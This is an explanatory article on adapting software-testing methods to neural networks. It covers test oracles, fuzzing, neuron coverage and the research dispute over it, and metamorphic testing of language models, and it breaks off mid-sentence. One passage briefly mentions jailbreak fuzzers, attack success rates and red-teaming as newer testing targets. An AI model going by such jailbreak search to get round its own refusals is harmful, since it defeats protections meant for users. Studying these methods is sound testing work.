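# Carrying software-testing methods from image classifiers over to large language models

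## How were image classifiers tested like software, and what changes with language models?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Engineers have developed methods for this over several decades. From about 2017, some of them tried those methods on neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the early targets were image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "7". After 2022, many researchers in the field turned to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and had to change many of the methods.

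### Four ideas from ordinary software

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial, since an input of 12 should give 144. Most programs have no such rule, so someone has to read the outputs one by one. This is the test oracle problem, and it matters because a computer can generate a million inputs overnight, but no person can check that many outputs. A few failures can be recognised without a specification. A crash, for example, is almost always wrong whatever the program is for, and Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle.

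Fuzzing exploits that exception. It tests a system by repeatedly altering inputs, running the system on them and keeping the alterations that look useful, though its first form was cruder. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces the idea to a stormy night when rain on a phone line added stray characters to one author's commands and programs began to crash. The researchers then fed random characters to 88 standard UNIX programs and crashed between 25% and 33% of them on each version of UNIX they tried. They did not check whether the programs that didn't crash gave correct output.

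Later fuzzers kept records of earlier inputs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), for example, records which branches of the code each input takes. It queues any input that takes a new branch as a seed, an input kept for further alteration, and discards the rest. AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports a trial on the utility `patch` that started from a dummy text file. Blind alteration reached 265 branches, while AFL's guided search reached 2,597.

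AFL's record of branches is one example of a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of a system, or of its possible behaviour, a set of tests has exercised. The simplest criterion counts statements. If the tests run eight lines of a ten-line program, statement coverage is 80%. Engineers use such numbers to guide a search, as AFL does. They also use them for a more demanding purpose, as evidence of test adequacy, that is, of whether a set of tests is good enough to support a conclusion about the system. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites the example of the space-software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality. Running a line without a failure does not prove that the line is correct, but tests provide no evidence about lines they never run.

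When no oracle exists, a tester can sometimes check two outputs against each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path uses real links, but hard to check that no shorter path exists if the network is large. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the distances. A rule for how outputs should relate when inputs change in a known way is called a metamorphic relation. An everyday example from *MTGP* (2023) is that adding a filter to a Google Scholar search should never increase the number of results.

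Such relations can reveal a fault but cannot show that a program is correct. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, although the tester does not yet know which. The distances can also agree when both are wrong, as they would if the program returned 7 for every pair of points.

### Counting neurons

An image classifier passes pixels through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the resulting number. The last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. To test such a network, people normally label some pictures by hand and count how many the network gets wrong. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, includes 10,000 test pictures.

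By 2017 there were good reasons to want more than accuracy on a labelled test set. Labels cost money, and models with high accuracy had turned out to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. One alternative was mathematical proof. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes verification methods that can prove a property of a network or return a counterexample, but these either worked only on small networks or gave only approximate bounds. Testing can handle networks of realistic size, though it can't guarantee that a property holds.

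*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found errors by comparing networks with each other instead of with human labels. It took three networks for each of five tasks, including recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malicious files, and searched for inputs on which the three gave different answers. If two networks classify an image as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong, and this can be detected without a person labelling the image.

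They also needed a coverage criterion, and code coverage was useless. The code of a neural network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications that runs in full for every picture. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating under 10% of the neurons. So they counted neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

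$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", which would count only neurons active on every input. Its text and later work, such as Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, make clear that one input is enough.)

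A toy network with four neurons, all in one layer, and three test images shows how the count works. The numbers are invented.

| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Image C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, image A activates n1 and n3, so coverage starts at 50%. Image B activates the same two neurons and adds nothing. Image C adds n2, which brings coverage to 75%. No image activates n4. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers coverage to 50% for the same network and images, because image A then activates only n1, image B activates n1 and n3, and image C activates nothing. Usman and colleagues also measured a large drop in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. The standard MNIST tests reached 100% coverage at a threshold of 0 and about 24% at a threshold of 0.75.

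*DeepXplore* combines both ideas in one search. It starts from a picture x that all the networks place in the same class c, picks one network j at random and one neuron n that no test has yet activated, and changes the picture so as to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k that the picture belongs to class c, f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron, and the two λ values set the balance between the terms. The first term keeps the other networks confident in the original answer, the second lowers network j's confidence in it, and the third activates the idle neuron. Because the expression is differentiable, the program can compute which change to each pixel raises it fastest, take a small step in that direction and repeat. Constraints keep the picture plausible. In some runs the program may only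 brighten or darken it, and in others it may only add small black patches that look like dirt on a lens.

The search produced an error-revealing input about once a second on a laptop, averaged over all fifteen networks. The generated inputs also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when given a slightly darker version of the same picture. Finding real failures like this without labels was new. However, the oracle misses any mistake that all three networks share, because the networks then don't disagree. The three digit classifiers probably shared some mistakes, since they came from one family of designs and learned from the same training images.

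### Finer measures and fuzzing loops

Ma and colleagues thought a single on-or-off threshold too coarse. They first ran the training images through the network to record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and then defined several measures on top. Together with the original they make up the neuron coverage criteria. On the toy network they look like this:

- Activation ranges (k-multisection neuron coverage): divide each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and count the sections that tests reach. If n1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 reach three of its four sections.
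- Boundary values (neuron boundary coverage): count how often a test pushes a neuron above its recorded maximum or below its minimum. If n3 never exceeded 0.7 in training, image B covers one of the eight boundaries. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper four.
- Top-k neurons (top-k neuron coverage): count the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for some test. With k = 1 these are n1, n3 and n2, so coverage is 75%.

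Ma and colleagues tested whether the coverage measures were related to defects by adding adversarial examples to the ordinary tests, and coverage rose. On LeNet-4, another digit classifier, one kind of attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage may be associated with a better chance of finding defects. But the added examples doubled the test set from 10,000 images to 20,000, and adding tests can never lower coverage, so part of the rise may come simply from having more images. Researchers later had a long dispute over whether coverage is a guide to finding defects.

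*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) implements the full AFL-style loop. It starts with a few seeds, alters one at random, runs the network on it and records the activations of a chosen layer as a list of numbers. If that list is further than a set distance from every list recorded so far, the altered input becomes a new seed. Odena and Goodfellow preferred distance to neuron coverage because a handful of images can activate nearly every neuron, after which coverage can no longer guide the fuzzer.

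The oracles were deliberately simple. One checked for "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation and the nearest thing a network has to a crash. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with an unsafe formula on purpose. The fuzzer triggered the error in all ten runs, while random search triggered it in none of ten. Another oracle compared a network with a copy stored at lower numerical precision. The two agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but the fuzzer found a small alteration that made them disagree for about 70% of the images it tried.

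Neither oracle covers the most common failure, a wrong label. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used a metamorphic relation for that: if an alteration leaves a picture's content unchanged to a human eye, the label should not change either. Its fuzzer has eight alterations, four that change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, noise) and four that move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating), and it restricts both kinds to preserve the content. It can move a picture's pixels only once, since repeated rotations and shears soon make a digit unrecognizable. It can change pixel values repeatedly, as long as the combined changes affect only a few pixels or alter many only slightly. The conference version (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reported that 98% of the altered pictures kept their meaning, and that the tool found more defects, and more varied ones, than TensorFuzz or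 DeepTest, an earlier tool for self-driving networks.

The choice of coverage criterion affected how many error-triggering images this fuzzing loop found. Across seven networks, runs guided by plain neuron coverage found about 19,500, while runs that rewarded unusually low neuron activation found about 54,200. On one network, the neuron coverage runs found no errors. Coverage had stopped rising after 24 batches, so the fuzzer kept no new seeds and continued making single small changes to old ones. However, many of the error-triggering images may share a cause, so the totals don't measure the number of distinct faults.

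### What a language model does differently

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of France is", the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. It often picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

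Odena and Goodfellow had already fuzzed a very small language model in 2018. They trained a network on a file of Shakespeare to predict one character at a time, and altered the opening string by deleting, adding or replacing single characters. They measured coverage using the hidden state, the list of numbers that a network computes inside a layer while processing an input. The oracle had two rules: the model should not repeat a word too many times in a row or produce any of ten blacklisted words. After 24 hours, the guided fuzzer had made the model produce six of the ten words and random search had made it produce one, while both had found repetitions. Each method was run only once, so the gap is suggestive at most.

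The experiment is more useful as a record of what made the problem tractable. The two men had an oracle that they could apply with a few lines of code, and their edits did not need to preserve meaning. They reset the random number generator before every sample, so each string always produced the same continuation. They had also trained the network themselves and could read every number inside it. Someone testing a modern chatbot has almost none of these advantages.

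The first thing to change is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, one of them right, whereas a request to summarise a contract has thousands of acceptable answers, and a bad summary may differ from a good one by a single figure. Comparing the output with a stored answer would fail most good summaries, and a blacklist catches only what someone thought to put on it. The text has to be read, either by a person, at the same cost as before, or by a judge model, which acts as the oracle by scoring another model's answers. A judge model also makes mistakes, so the tester has to account for errors in both systems.

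Edits are also harder to control in text. A 7 rotated by a few degrees is still a 7, and *DeepHunter* could keep its alterations small by counting pixels. Counting changed characters or words does not reliably measure how much a text's meaning has changed. Changing "now" to "not" alters one character and can reverse an instruction, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning. A metamorphic relation is only as sound as its edits, because a changed answer is not a failure if the edit changed the question's meaning. *DeepXplore* could also adjust a pixel slightly in the right direction, but text is discrete, and a user cannot type anything halfway between two words.

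When a language model samples its answers at random, a tester has to measure how often a prompt fails, not just whether it fails. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt one time in twenty, a tester who tries the prompt three times will see nothing wrong in 86% of cases (0.95³). Even without sampling, results may not repeat exactly, because large sums on graphics processors can come out slightly differently from one run to the next, as Odena and Goodfellow noted.

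Language models are also much larger. *DeepGauge* and *DeepHunter* count 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50, the largest network in their experiments. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has about 4.7 million in its feed-forward layers alone, and computes them again for every token. A long prompt therefore gives each neuron hundreds of chances to cross the threshold, so it is unclear what "activated by a test" should mean.

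The companies behind the strongest commercial language models let customers send and receive text but withhold the weights (the learned numbers that define the network) and the training data. Without the weights, outside testers cannot see neuron outputs or compute the gradients that guide a *DeepXplore*-style search. Without the training data, they cannot record the neuron output ranges that the measures in *DeepGauge* use, which is often a problem for openly downloadable models too. Metamorphic relations carry over best, because they need only inputs and outputs. A fuzzer also works if it is guided by the text the model returns.

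### The turn after 2022

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers who had tested image classifiers soon turned to language models. Lei Ma and Felix Juefei-Xu, who both worked on *DeepGauge* and *DeepHunter*, also worked on LUNA (2023), which builds a simplified map of a language model's hidden states and uses it to look for untrustworthy output. Xiaowei Huang, who led the 2018 survey of verification and testing for neural networks, led another in 2023 on the same questions for language models.

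Testers now look for different failures, because a misread digit matters less for a chatbot than a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Fuzzers that search for jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests for which a judge decides the jailbreak worked. This fuzzing overlaps with red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and which AI companies took up largely on their own. Reading answers is now the step that takes the most effort, which strengthens the case for test prioritisation, or ordering tests so that those most likely to reveal failures are run or labelled first.

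A second line of research, which grew up at the same time and goes by very similar names, uses language models to test other software. For example, a programmer can ask a language model to write tests for a sorting function. The system under test is the sorting function, an ordinary program that a few lines of code can check. When the system under test is a language model, the aim is to find errors in the model's own answers. Some jailbreak fuzzers do both, using one language model to write prompts that test another, but the failures they are meant to find are the second model's.

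## What did the dispute over neuron coverage show?

Supporters of neuron coverage argued by analogy with code. If neurons do for a network roughly what lines do for a program, tests that activate more neurons should exercise more of what the network has learned and expose more of its mistakes. If this were true, testers could judge how thorough a test set was without labelling any images, and a fuzzer could look for inputs that increased coverage.

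Several research groups tested the idea between 2019 and 2022, mostly on the kind of small image classifier its supporters had used, and got largely negative results. Defenders responded with a redesigned criterion, which researchers were still debating in 2026.

### Does coverage deserve the credit?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised an early objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. A coverage criterion divides the space of possible network behaviour into many small cells, such as the sections of each neuron's output range. In a preliminary experiment, they found adversarial examples throughout this space, while the available natural pictures were very sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find some almost wherever it looks. It may also enter many new cells, but entering them is not the reason it finds faults.

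*DeepXplore*, for example, would still search for disagreements between networks if the term that activates idle neurons were removed. When such a tool reaches high coverage and also finds many faults, the coverage may have contributed little or nothing to finding them. To find out, someone had to vary the coverage and check whether the number of faults found changed with it.

### Raising coverage on purpose

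Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying two standard methods for making adversarial examples, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, within a fixed limit per pixel. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network. They added a term to each method that penalises a layer when a few of its neurons produce most of its output. Reducing the penalty evens out the activity and lifts idle neurons above the threshold, so coverage rises.

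They ran the modified attacks on eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car, and varied the weight of the new term. Each run altered 100 pictures, producing 2,095 test sets across all runs. For each set, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and compared it with three qualities they wanted in a test set. Each row below summarises 64 correlations.

| Desired quality | How they measured it | Strong correlation in the hoped-for direction | Correlation in the wrong direction |
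|---|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | Share of pictures that fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| Natural pictures | Two automatic scores of image realism | 1 | 44 |
| Varied predictions | How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

The result for naturalness is the clearest. A plausible cause of the skewed predictions is that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search that rewards activation pushes pictures towards those classes.

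Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Of the correlations, 58% were weak and about a third were positive. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for one digit classifier and −0.23 for another of similar design. Average attack success did fall from 65% without the new term to 35% at its heaviest weight, but adding any second goal to an attack is likely to make it less effective at the first. The results better support the conclusion that coverage was an unreliable guide to defects. The researchers themselves describe a lack of correlation, and they warn against making coverage the goal of test generation but do not call the measure useless.

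The experiment in *DeepGauge* had doubled the test set by adding adversarial examples. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured how much the increase in size mattered. In an object classifier, 5,000 ordinary pictures covered 58.53% of the neuron output sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.50%. At least in this case, the rise that had looked like sensitivity to defects was no larger than the rise from adding the same number of ordinary pictures.

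They then held test-set size fixed. For each combination of network and attack, they assembled 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, each a random mix of natural and adversarial ones, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. For the output-section measure, the correlation was at least moderately positive in only one of 29 combinations and negative in 13. The best neuron measure, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds their training maximum, had at least a moderate positive correlation in five of the 29.

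Even some of those successes may have had little to do with faults. On one object classifier, this measure's correlation with the share of adversarial examples was 0.72 when a crude one-step attack generated them, but 0.14 or less with three attacks that keep their changes small. Chen, Yan and colleagues think the crude attack produces pictures that are less like natural ones and so more easily push neurons outside their usual range. If so, the measure was detecting unusual inputs, which do not necessarily reveal faults.

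They got better results with surprise coverage, which measures how far a test's activations differ from those of the training data. One version had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial examples on five of nine networks. However, surprise coverage needs an upper limit beyond which an input counts as irrelevant, and nobody had a good rule for choosing one. On the same object classifier, lowering the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs changed the correlation from 0.71 to −0.86.

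### Retraining on the failures

Programmers look for faults so they can fix them. The nearest equivalent for a network is to add the inputs it got wrong to its training data, with correct labels, and train it again. If coverage works as intended, training on inputs with higher neuron coverage should produce a better network.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested this on eight classifiers in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. For each classifier, they built a series of eleven training sets, at each step adding the 250 altered images that raised coverage most. They retrained the network on each set and then attacked it. Coverage grew along the series, but none of the eleven measures of robustness improved steadily with it.

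They also compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, with PGD, which ignores coverage. Each made 1,000 images per network. PGD fooled seven of the eight networks at least 99.8% of the time, while DeepHunter's rate ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter did better on the eighth, by 94.4% to 88.7%. PGD also changed individual pixels far less, but this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan, Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Shifting a digit sideways, for example, changes many pixels completely but leaves the digit readable.

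Another of their experiments tests Li and colleagues' objection almost directly. They altered the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage during its search, and it still succeeded almost every time. An attacker therefore does not need to activate new neurons to fool these networks.

One criterion from *DeepGauge* did even worse. It counts the distinct combinations of most-active neurons that a test set produces. The count rose almost linearly with the number of images, and at nearly the same rate for ordinary images as for adversarial ones, so it was in effect measuring the size of the test set.

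Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with a larger network and added a set of higher-resolution satellite photographs. They confirmed that robustness did not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient attacks found more failures. They also introduced a cleaner comparison, in which they divided the altered images that a network misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. If new coverage is valuable, training on the first group should work better. Across eleven measures they found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A larger experiment might still reveal a small advantage, but there was no sign of one large enough to justify using coverage to choose tests.

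Their remaining result is more favorable to coverage-guided tools. Retraining a network on gradient attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. Yan, Tao and colleagues had seen something similar. To test whether this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur a picture while a gradient attack only adjusts pixel values, Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to adjusting pixel values. The failures still resisted repair. The two methods seem to find different defects, so the one that finds fewer is still worth running. The experiment does not show whether coverage guidance explains the difference, because it did not include a version of DeepHunter with that guidance switched off, and random alterations alone might have found the same defects.

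### Measuring layers instead of neurons

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted much of this criticism and attributed the problem to the unit of measurement. A neuron below the threshold still passes its value to the next layer, whereas a line of code that does not run has no effect on the result. Neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, and counting them one at a time misses this pattern. In a small digit classifier whose final layer had two neurons, pictures of the digit 1 alone brought that layer's neuron coverage to its maximum. Adding the other nine digits would make the test set far more varied without changing the score.

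They drew up eight requirements for a better criterion. It should, for example, use the exact outputs instead of an on-or-off threshold, reflect how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the user to choose. Their own criterion, NLC (for "neural coverage", with the L standing for "layer"), starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer. For neurons i and j with outputs o_i and o_j, this is

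$$\sigma_{ij} = \mathrm{E}\big[(o_i - \mathrm{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathrm{E}[o_j])\big]$$

where E is the average over the tests. It is far from zero when the two outputs move together or in opposition. When i and j are the same neuron it is the variance, which measures how widely that neuron's output spreads. NLC adds up the sizes of all these numbers, divides by the number of pairs, and sums over the layers:

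$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\sigma_{ij}|$$

where m_l is the number of neurons in layer l. Suppose a layer held only neurons n1 and n3 of the toy network used earlier to explain neuron coverage. Over images A, B and C their variances are 0.082 and 0.109 and their covariance is 0.042, so the layer's score is (0.082 + 0.109 + 2 × 0.042) / 4, or about 0.07. More varied activity gives a higher score.

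Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on nine networks, including some that handled text or generated images. They report that it tracks the diversity of a test set, and that a fuzzer guided by it finds more errors, and more kinds of error, using more natural inputs. They also tried to check whether the criteria respond to faults or just to unusual inputs. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 test pictures, keeping only changes that didn't alter the network's answer, and argued that this set should score lower than the full 10,000 ordinary pictures. Of the criteria they compared, only NLC ranked the sets that way.

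A reworked version of the study that had fixed the size of test sets also supported a link between coverage and diversity. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) counted the classes in each test set and found that several of the neuron measures rose with that number. In sets limited to a tenth of the classes, these measures correlated positively with the share of inputs the network got wrong, but in sets that included every class they did not. Surprise coverage, by contrast, tracked errors but not diversity. Yan, Chen and colleagues suggested starting a coverage-guided fuzzer from pictures of only a few classes. Coverage is therefore useful, but much less so than its supporters had hoped, and testers can also check which classes a labelled test set includes by looking at the labels.

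Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examined NLC and concluded that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to invent surprise coverage, a competing approach.) Their main complaint is that adding tests can lower the NLC score, which can never happen with statement coverage. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The variance is 100. If we keep those tests and add two more with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5.

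Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and updated the score only when a new input increased it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores the other two tests and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5 after all four tests. To measure the effect in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times. On a collection of small photographs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22%, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the difference reached 10.42%. If two test sets' scores differ by 5%, the order of the tests could therefore change which set scores higher.

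They found other problems in the formula. NLC has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. In every network they tried, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the sum over layers, so the score gives little of the layer-by-layer picture it was designed to provide. They suggest reporting each layer separately. They also propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects the shape of the data, but concede that this would not stop the scores from falling.

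Kim and colleagues question the evidence for NLC partly because a test set made entirely of rare cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested, so a good coverage measure need not rank it highest. They also looked for a counterexample to the assumed ranking of the noisy pictures. They took 101 copies of a network into which a tool had planted faults resembling developers' mistakes, and counted how many of these faulty copies each test set exposed. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 and the noisy pictures 46, even though the noisy pictures left the original network's answers unchanged. A difference of two is too small to show that the noisy pictures are better, but it makes the assumed ranking doubtful. Kim and colleagues had no such objection to the fuzzing experiments and agree that NLC could help to guide a test generator, but it is weaker as a measure of whether testing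 has been adequate.

### Lessons for later work

1. **Validate a criterion against real faults.** Most of these experiments, by critics and defenders alike, treated successful adversarial examples as the faults to be found. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also worry about ordinary misclassifications, badly chosen settings and mistakes in training code. They recommend testing criteria on faults that developers have actually met, or on planted ones until someone assembles a good collection.
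2. **Control for test-set size and novelty.** Chen, Yan and colleagues showed that extra ordinary pictures can raise coverage as much as adversarial ones. Test sets should be equally large, and they should include unusual inputs that the model handles correctly, so that a criterion gets no credit for merely noticing that an input is odd.
3. **Require valid, natural inputs.** In the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues, pushing coverage up usually made pictures less realistic. A failure on a picture that no camera would produce is weak evidence about how the network will behave in use.
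4. **Compare with simple baselines.** Yan, Tao and colleagues found that a standard attack with no interest in coverage usually beat a coverage-guided fuzzer, and that one elaborate criterion did little more than count images. Neither fact was visible until someone ran the simpler method alongside.
5. **Count distinct failures as well as total failures.** By total failures, the gradient attacks in Yang and colleagues' replication were plainly better than DeepHunter. The total hid the fact that DeepHunter was finding defects that retraining on those attacks did not repair.

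## How does metamorphic testing work on language models, and what does it find?

Metamorphic testing needed the least change for language models because it uses only inputs and outputs. But relations between texts are seldom as exact as those between distances in a network, since two sentences that mean nearly the same thing may require slightly different answers.

### One test, step by step

A test begins with a source input, which can be any text the tester has to hand. A program transforms it into a follow-up input, the model answers both, and the program checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. Written out, a metamorphic relation is an implication:

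$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here x₁ is the source input, x₂ is the follow-up input, and f is the model. R_i relates the inputs ("x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁") and R_o relates the outputs ("the two labels are the same"). The program reports a violation when its checks indicate that R_i holds and R_o does not. If the rule is sound and both checks are correct, the model has made at least one mistake. Otherwise, the report may be a false alarm.

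Sentiment analysis, in which a model judges how positive or negative a text is, provides a simple example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took a tweet urging the airline JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba and replaced "Cuba" with "Canada". At least one of the models they tested changed its prediction, which is a true violation because the destination has no bearing on the writer's mood.

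Replacing a word with a synonym is riskier. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". If the model can answer only "positive", "neutral" or "negative", its answer should stay the same, because both reviews are positive. If it gives a score from 0 to 1, the second review should score higher. A test that tolerates a difference of up to 0.1 would wrongly report an error if the score rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

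*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a question-answering test from the tool of the same name. The input is a sentence defining a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms, followed by a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer. The transformation adds random spaces, which should not change the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. The program could detect this conflict without any knowledge of geology. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't say so, and "unknown" is therefore the right answer under these instructions.

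The false alarm comes from another of the tool's transformations, which misspells words. In an example from the larger study behind the tool, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the transformation changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" The altered question no longer makes sense, so a model that stops answering "Santiago" has not failed.

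### Translation, tweets and word pairs

Metamorphic testing was twenty years old before it reached language software. Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found no paper before 2018 that met their criteria. Machine translation was an early target, and 14 of the 44 papers they kept supplied relations for it. Under one such relation, replacing a word with another of the same kind should leave the rest of the translation unchanged. This is easy to automate, but it can easily flag correct translations. If "The boy is tired" becomes "The girl is tired", a correct French translation changes the article and the adjective as well as the noun. Cho and colleagues list eight translation studies that measured false positives, reported violations that are not real faults. The highest rate in each study was between 22% and 57%.

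Ribeiro and colleagues' method, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and the columns are three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple sentences with known answers. Invariance tests change something in the input that should not affect the output, and directional tests change something that should shift the output in a particular direction. The last two kinds check metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text.

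"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports tests run in late 2019 on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold. An invariance test counted as failed only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Switching place names changed 7.0% of Microsoft's predictions, 20.8% of Google's and 14.8% of Amazon's. Adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame" made Google's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Both results are hard to explain as false alarms.

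The three services did worst, however, on the tests with known answers. They failed between 90.4% and 100% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". An invariance test that replaced "plane" with "flight" would probably have missed this, because a model that ignores the last clause would give the same wrong answer to both versions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helped people. A Microsoft team spent about five hours using it on a product they already tested heavily, and found faults they had not known about. In a separate experiment with 18 participants, people given the list of abilities and a set of templates found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing in two hours, compared with 2.2 for people given neither. The participants wrote only tests with known answers, so the experiment supports using the list and templates but did not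 test the metamorphic relations.

In most relations of this period, the tester changed one input and the output was supposed to stay the same. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, built relations from two or three inputs at once. Their systematicity relation uses a pair of film reviews. If the model scores review A as more positive than review B, it should still do so after the tester adds the same neutral sentence, such as "Thank you", to both. One collection of 10,605 reviews yields more than 112 million pairs. The sentiment model reversed the order in 4.5% to 10% of them, depending on the sentence added. The relation sets no minimum gap between the scores, so a swap between two nearly tied reviews counts as much as one between reviews with very different scores.

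The model had misclassified some of the reviews that caused the most violations, which suggests that instability can indicate mistakes. But it had also misclassified some reviews that caused no violations, including one that called a film "this wretched work", which it rated as positive.

Manino and colleagues tested transitivity on a model that decides whether two words are synonyms. If the model accepts A and B as synonyms, and B and C, it should also accept A and C. In English, it failed to do so for 80.9% of triples. This figure is hard to interpret because a violation can come from a fault in the rule or in any of the model's three judgements. Synonymy is not strictly transitive, since "present" can mean "gift" or "current" but those two words are not synonyms. Many of the model's first two judgements were also probably wrong, because the researchers drew words at random and kept the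 triples in which the model had accepted the first two pairs.

### What 36 relations found

Cho and colleagues worked on a larger scale and with newer models. From their 44 papers they extracted 191 relations covering 24 language tasks, and they built 36 of these into LLMorph. They ran them on four tasks:

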